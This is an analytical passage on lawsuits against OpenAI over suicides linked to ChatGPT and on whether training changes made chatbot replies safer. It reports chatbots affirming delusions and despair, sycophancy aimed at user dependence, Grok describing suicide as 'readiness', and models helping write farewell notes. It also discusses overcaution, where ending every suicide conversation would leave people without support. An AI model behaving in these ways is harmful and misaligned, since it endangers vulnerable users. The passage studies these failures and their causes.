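The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33 on 1 December. The Focal is a local news site, so the figure is provisional until the court's own list confirms it. One of the newer plaintiffs is Mathias Habib's father, whom KQED interviewed for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Even if the number is right, the rise from 12 to 33 isn't evidence that harmful replies became more common, because many of the lawsuits concern conversations from 2025, and OpenAI had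 reported around the time the cases were coordinated that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

#### Product or service?

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Strict liability, which can make a company responsible for harm from a defective product even if the company took reasonable care, generally doesn't apply to services. According to The San Francisco Focal, the families reply that design choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects.

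OpenAI is making the same argument in Florida. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October the company asked a federal court there to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product.

A ruling that chatbots aren't products would make the cases brought by the Raines and other families harder to prove but wouldn't end them, because the families also claim negligence, which can apply to a service. National Law Review expects the answer to the product question to be "dispositive", which seems too strong.

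A recent social media case may help the families. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in June 2026. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user, regardless of the content she saw there. A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content, because the company's own model writes the content. This weakens a possible defence under Section 230, the federal immunity for material that other people post. But it gives OpenAI more room to argue that the families are really suing over speech.

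#### Soelberg and Gavalas

One ruling has discussed causation without deciding it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate because the estate of his mother, Adams, was already suing in state court over the same events. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. A court could therefore find that the same replies were a legal cause of one death but not the other.

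The lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google in March 2026 alleges that Gemini itself supplied the dangerous story. Raine and Shamblin, by contrast, had written about suicidal thoughts before they received the worst replies, so OpenAI can argue that they were already at risk. If the logs support the allegation against Gemini, Google will find it harder to make that argument and may have to rely more on the crisis referrals it says Gemini gave.

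#### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Their examples of harm include replies that promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, dangerous medical advice, and the encouragement of delusions. They also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

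The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so they don't amount to eight independent investigations. The states have an easier task than the families, because a company can mislead the public about safety even if no one can prove what caused a particular death.

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida has asked its judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November. Neither order would do much directly for a suicidal person who uses an existing chatbot.

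OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the eight lawsuits. After Florida's motion, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

### What would a court have to find?

The answer depends on the legal claim. Simplified, the main ones are:

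| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Must ChatGPT be a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design, under strict liability | The design was unsafe and contributed to the death | Yes |
| Failure to warn, under strict liability | OpenAI knew or could have known of the risk, and an adequate warning would have made a difference | Yes |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this contributed to the death | No |
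| Negligence based on the law against assisting suicide | A breach of that law contributed to the death | No |
| The states' main charge | OpenAI made false or misleading claims about safety | No |

California courts usually test causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts alone would not defeat his parents' claim. If a jury agreed that he had misused ChatGPT, it might reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim, because California generally divides responsibility according to fault. OpenAI could also argue that suicide is a person's own independent act, which courts have traditionally treated as breaking the chain of causation, though they recognise exceptions.

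The claim based on assisted suicide looks the hardest to prove. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that four of the first eight cases, including Shamblin's, make this claim. The California law covers *deliberate* aid or encouragement. A chatbot can't break the law itself, so the families would presumably have to show that people at OpenAI acted with intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone there wanted a user to die.

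Statistics alone would rarely prove that replies caused an individual death, even if researchers had good ones. Suppose a person's risk of dying in a certain month is $p_0$ without the harmful replies and $p_1$ with them. In the simplest case, where the replies never protect anyone, the chance that they made the difference to a death is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

In an invented example, the replies raise the risk of death from 10% to 15%, so one in three of the deaths would not have happened without them. A family relying on this figure alone would still fall short of the usual civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not. The replies would have to more than double the risk for the figure to pass 50%. A family therefore needs evidence about the individual, such as a moment when he hesitated and the chatbot argued against his hesitation.

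### Would a verdict identify the training at fault?

A jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding why the model wrote what it did. The plaintiffs' memorandum lists persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, insistence on continuing the conversation and round-the-clock availability as harmful features. Memory and availability are product choices, not results of training. The families could propose a filter that blocks certain replies as evidence that a safer design was possible. Jurors could accept that evidence whether the replies came from training on raters' approval or users' clicks, training for warmth, or imitation of human text.

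National Law Review notes that developers may object that nobody can link a specific output to a particular piece of programming. This is partly right, but experiments on the training could still narrow down the cause, although a court can reach a verdict without requesting them.

A verdict in OpenAI's favour would be no more informative about training, because jurors could reach it without finding that the reward favoured safe replies. They might decide that Raine would have died anyway or that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

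Documents exchanged before trial could reveal more. National Law Review predicts that the plaintiffs will ask for internal safety evaluations, records of attempts to provoke bad replies, and discussions of known risks. If they also obtained GPT-4o's reward model, an expert could test whether it scored the replies that Alice Carrier received higher than alternatives. But the court might keep the results confidential, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* could end the case before anyone runs the test.

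## Have changes to training made the replies safer?

Developers have changed how they train chatbots several times since 2022, and each change is a rough test of an explanation for harmful replies. If these replies become rarer when a developer changes only the reward, the old reward was probably part of the cause. When the developer also changes the model, example replies and filters, a similar drop may well mean the chatbot is safer, but it is much harder to tell why the old one failed.

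### A separate score for harm

In ordinary RLHF, a rater makes one overall choice between two replies, so the reward model combines warmth, accuracy and safety in a single score. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) tried scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers labelled each reply safe or unsafe, then ranked the replies once for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones, whereas an ordinary reward model has no natural zero point to separate the two.

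Training then looks for the most helpful model that stays within a limit on harm:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\;\le\;0$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the model's reply. The averages run over many prompts and replies, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To solve this, the researchers turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\mu$:

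$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\big)\Big]$$

While the model's average harm score is over the limit, training raises the weight $\mu$, which penalizes harm more heavily. Once the score is within the limit, training lowers $\mu$ and helpfulness counts for more. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived also subtracts from the reward, but by a fixed amount. Dai's team tried seven fixed weights, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable one.

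The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. The share of replies to the test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Separating the scores does not account for all of the improvement, because from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that still drew harmful replies and added them to the training set.

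A cleaner comparison used only the first-round replies. When the team trained the model in the conventional way on crowdworkers' single overall preferences, it became more helpful but improved much less on harm. Crowdworkers also agreed with one another less often about the overall preference (61.65%) than about helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%).

This is fairly good evidence for a general form of the approval explanation. When a single judgement has to cover both helpfulness and safety, a preference for helpful replies can outweigh safety, and reinforcement learning works better when harm is scored separately. The evidence is weaker for users in despair, because the example Dai and colleagues use is a question about how to become a serial killer, and the method handled only single exchanges.

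The limit also applies to the average cost of the replies. In an invented example with $d=0$, 98 replies have a cost of −1 and two very harmful replies have a cost of +20. The average is −0.58, so the model meets the limit. Conversations about suicide are rare enough that a model could give very harmful replies in them and still meet the limit, unless the developer sets a separate one for those conversations.

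### Safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that this made replies depend too much on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 model answered a question about igniting fireworks when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a version that asked for the same information in words that hinted at wrongdoing. ChatGPT's alleged answer to Adam Raine after he mentioned a fictional character looks like a similar failure.

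OpenAI's replacement, safe completion, judges what the reply gives away and pays less attention to what the user seems to intend. The reward for a reply is

$$r = h\times s$$

where $s$ is a safety score and $h$ a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked. It can also earn one indirectly, by supporting the user's "underlying well-being and goals" with a clear explanation and a useful alternative. This is a direct attempt to reward something closer to wellbeing than approval, though another model still has to estimate it from the text of the conversation.

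Multiplying the scores has a different effect from adding them, as an invented example shows:

| Reply to a dangerous request | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Weighted sum, $0.6h+0.4s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The weighted sum scores the full answer higher than the bare refusal, but the product gives a completely unsafe reply a score of zero, however much the user would like it.

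Multiplying the scores gives less protection against mildly harmful replies. If a warm reply gently agrees with a user that nothing will improve, and the safety model rates this as a minor lapse ($s=0.8$), then with $h=0.9$ the reward is 0.72. A fully safe reply with $h=0.6$ gets only 0.60. The method therefore depends on the safety model rating replies that gently affirm hopelessness as seriously harmful.

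OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the others. On openly malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. They also judged a third fewer of its replies clearly unsafe.

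Because the two versions were otherwise alike, the new safety training almost certainly caused these differences. The result supports the idea that models gave some practical assistance because they were trained to judge requests by how they sounded. It does not test the claim that chatbots learn from approval to affirm despair or delusion, because the harm categories Yuan and colleagues report are illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, not self-harm.

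### Training GPT-5 with clinicians

OpenAI says it built safe completions into GPT-5, which it launched in August 2025, but the default version from that month still did badly when users showed signs of delusion or dependence. On 3 October OpenAI replaced it with a version trained with help from mental health experts, who wrote ideal replies and rated the model's own. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, and used them to train and grade the model.

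| Subject of the test | August GPT-5, acceptable replies | October GPT-5, acceptable replies | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Automated graders produced the first two columns of results, while the clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o on separate sets of difficult conversations. Replies about suicide and self-harm improved least according to the automated graders and most according to the clinicians, though the different starting models may explain this.

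The August version of GPT-5 scored fairly well on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had long tested, but badly on delusions and emotional reliance. The company created tests for those two only with the October update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This pattern fits the explanation that training had left out certain kinds of conversation. It also suggests that safe completions alone were not enough, although Yuan's team tested GPT-5's reasoning version, while the August scores are for the faster default version.

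The new model is probably safer than the August version, but the test scores exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the August version was bound to score low. OpenAI also trained the new model with the same guides that defined a correct answer, which would help it score well.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the improvement came mainly from the clinicians' example replies or from a changed reward. Training on examples could fix a problem caused by the reward, and vice versa. For example, if raters had taught GPT-4o to affirm delusions, fine-tuning its successor on good examples might still reduce the behaviour.

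OpenAI's later figures concern long conversations, where the company had admitted its safeguards could weaken. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. A year later, Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

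That would cut the share of replies that break the policy from 14% to 1%. At 1%, a conversation with 50 replies would still have about a 40% chance of containing at least one such reply if failures were independent. The chance would be lower if failures clustered in certain conversations, and breaking the policy can be much less serious than encouraging someone to die.

### A benchmark for ordinary distress

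The conversations in the lawsuits often began with loneliness, anxiety or family quarrels, so tests of emergencies can miss much of what happened in them. In September 2026, OpenAI published MentalHealthBench, a set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) states that most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies.

Models have improved on the benchmark but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Nepal and colleagues found a similar weakness in their audit. The benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute and 28.3% are emergencies. For each conversation, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good reply and a third reviewed them. Each criterion can add or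 subtract up to ten points, depending on its clinical importance.

OpenAI wrote the benchmark, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so Diario TI cautions against treating them as independent clinical validation. Using graders from several companies would partly address this problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) does so for mental health conversations from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for two of its October models, has sections on MentalHealthBench and on tests with adversarial simulated users.

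### What independent tests found

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London compared five models, providing a useful check on OpenAI's claims. Digital Trends reports that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness' as New AI Safety Tests* reports that GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the simulated user's delusions, Claude urged him to log off, and Grok presented suicide to him as "readiness".

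The researchers placed Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro in the riskier group with GPT-4o, although both are much newer. General progress in language models is therefore not enough to make replies safe. Each developer's training goals seem to matter, but the study can't show which part of the training made the difference.

The broadest independent test is a mental health evaluation published on 31 August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. The team simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges graded each conversation for 14 behaviours, which the team had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The evaluation therefore relied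 on the cooperation of two companies whose models it tested, and Transluce has published a template of the agreements it signed.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often connected users with human support. Digital Trends reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

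Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The comparison between old and new models is much more informative than the rates, because all the models were tested with the same users.

An explanation specific to OpenAI also can't account for the high rates in all three companies' older models. OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up clicks may have made GPT-4o worse, but it can't have caused similar behaviour in Claude and Gemini. The companies may have shared a cause, and Transluce's results fit several possible ones, such as raters who liked agreement, training on human text that continues whatever came before, or a lack of training data on delusions.

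#### Tasks that hide a crisis

Most of the remaining problems in Transluce's test arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Newer models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said of the distress behind such requests, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

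These failures look more like following instructions too readily than like flattery. Training that mainly reduced the tendency to please would probably produce this pattern, with affirmation becoming rare and compliance lasting longer. Alternatively, distress may be harder to recognise in a story or a letter than in a plain statement.

Other tests are less encouraging. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a character who told ChatGPT-5 about "purifying" himself and his wife with fire. The model did not challenge the idea at first, and suggested emergency services only after the scenario had escalated further. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* also found that GPT-5.5 still failed some simulated users badly. That study and Transluce's count different behaviours, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but reading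 only one would give the wrong idea of how much has improved.

### Many changes at once

Between GPT-4o and its successors, OpenAI changed the model, the safety reward, the example replies, the tests and the product around the model. The reported drop of about 65% in undesired replies about suicide and self-harm covers both the improved model and additional safeguards. If the new model had halved the failures and the safeguards had then stopped 30% of the rest, the total reduction would be

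$$1-(0.5\times 0.7)=65\%$$

The total would be the same if the model had removed 30% and the safeguards half of what remained, but then filters and routing, rather than training, would account for most of the reduction.

Transluce's evaluation helps a little here because it compared developer interfaces with consumer apps. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the addition of banners with crisis resources. The large improvement in replies about delusions, which was measured through the developer interfaces, therefore probably comes from the models themselves.

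This is consistent with Cantor and colleagues' finding that public websites were safer for single risky questions. A filter can block dangerous information in a single answer, but it would have to analyze the whole conversation to detect that a chatbot's replies were gradually becoming more accepting of a delusion.

Even so, "the models themselves" covers every stage of training. To isolate the effect of the reward, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-5 on the same examples, one with GPT-4o's reward model and one with the new reward, and test both with the same simulated users. The controlled safe-completion experiment came close to this design, but its reported results do not cover self-harm. No company has announced that its public chatbot uses the agreement penalty or the limit on persona drift, so the improvements do not show whether those remedies work.

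### Retiring GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model is the surest way to stop it from giving harmful replies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after rolling back the sycophantic update. Developers could still use the model, as Transluce did for its tests, so removing it from ChatGPT did not necessarily protect users of other companies' products.

OpenAI first dropped GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The next month, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a more careful model for a single message, which also upset users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" in a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced (Willison (2025)), and said ChatGPT would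 name the active model only when asked.

These protests are some evidence for the approval explanation, because people wanted to keep a model that was less safe than its replacement. But we can't tell from the protests which qualities people missed. Someone could value GPT-4o's humour, familiarity or help with fiction without wanting a chatbot that affirms despair. The protesters also weren't a random sample of users.

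Keeping GPT-4o available had harmful consequences. Bowen Wan used it in January and February 2026, months after OpenAI had started testing the routing system. Either the system did not move her conversations to a safer model or the switch did not help. A classifier that looks for emotional distress could easily miss her messages, which were about a medicine schedule and job interviews.

### Parental controls and trusted contacts

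Some safeguards try to involve another person rather than change the replies. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI (2025) also describes a system to predict whether a user is under 18 and move minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. In August 2025, the company had said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name a trusted emergency contact.

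Alerting a contact would address OpenAI's alleged failure to alert anyone about Raine's flagged messages. If the alerts worked, that still wouldn't support any explanation of the replies, because the model could write the same replies while a parent received an alert.

Parental controls also do not cover most of the people in the documented cases. Of the eight ChatGPT users in the suicide cases described earlier, only three were under 18. One of them, Mathias Habib, died after OpenAI had introduced the controls, but his lawyers' account does not mention whether his family used them.

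### Do cautious chatbots abandon people who want to talk?

A developer could reduce harmful replies to almost zero by making the chatbot end every conversation about suicide. That would leave some people with nobody to talk to at that moment, and it would look like a success in any test that counted only harmful replies.

The safe-completion experiment is the best evidence that training needn't force a choice between helpfulness and safety. Its graders gave a bare refusal the lowest possible score for helpfulness. The new model's safe replies to malicious prompts scored much higher, and the model was no less safe overall. Human reviewers also preferred its replies when asked to weigh both qualities, which challenges the approval explanation by showing that people can prefer safe replies when they are well written. However, the reviewers were judging replies to requests about illicit behaviour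 and were not in distress themselves.

The method cannot carry over unchanged to conversations about suicide. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, a model should disengage when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm. But a person who states an intention to die needs the model to stay in the conversation, and OpenAI's rules for distressed users direct it to do so.

Some later evidence is more relevant to these users. Transluce found that newer models connected people with human support more often, so they did not become safer merely by refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to discourage emotional reliance. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model thanked the user, explained that it could not replace other people, and asked what made talking to it feel easier. The question invites the user to keep talking, though a lonely person might still feel rejected. OpenAI also tested its safety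 summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them.

The October 2025 version of GPT-5 did slightly worse on a test of general facts. According to OpenAI, its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can reduce accuracy, but this drop is weak evidence of the same effect because it was small and the update combined several changes.

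None of these tests followed a person in crisis after a refusal, a referral or a switch of model. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people feel abandoned by these responses. For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about conversations that were not acute. To find out whether caution drives suicidal people away, researchers would have to ask those who left why they did so, and check whether they found help elsewhere.
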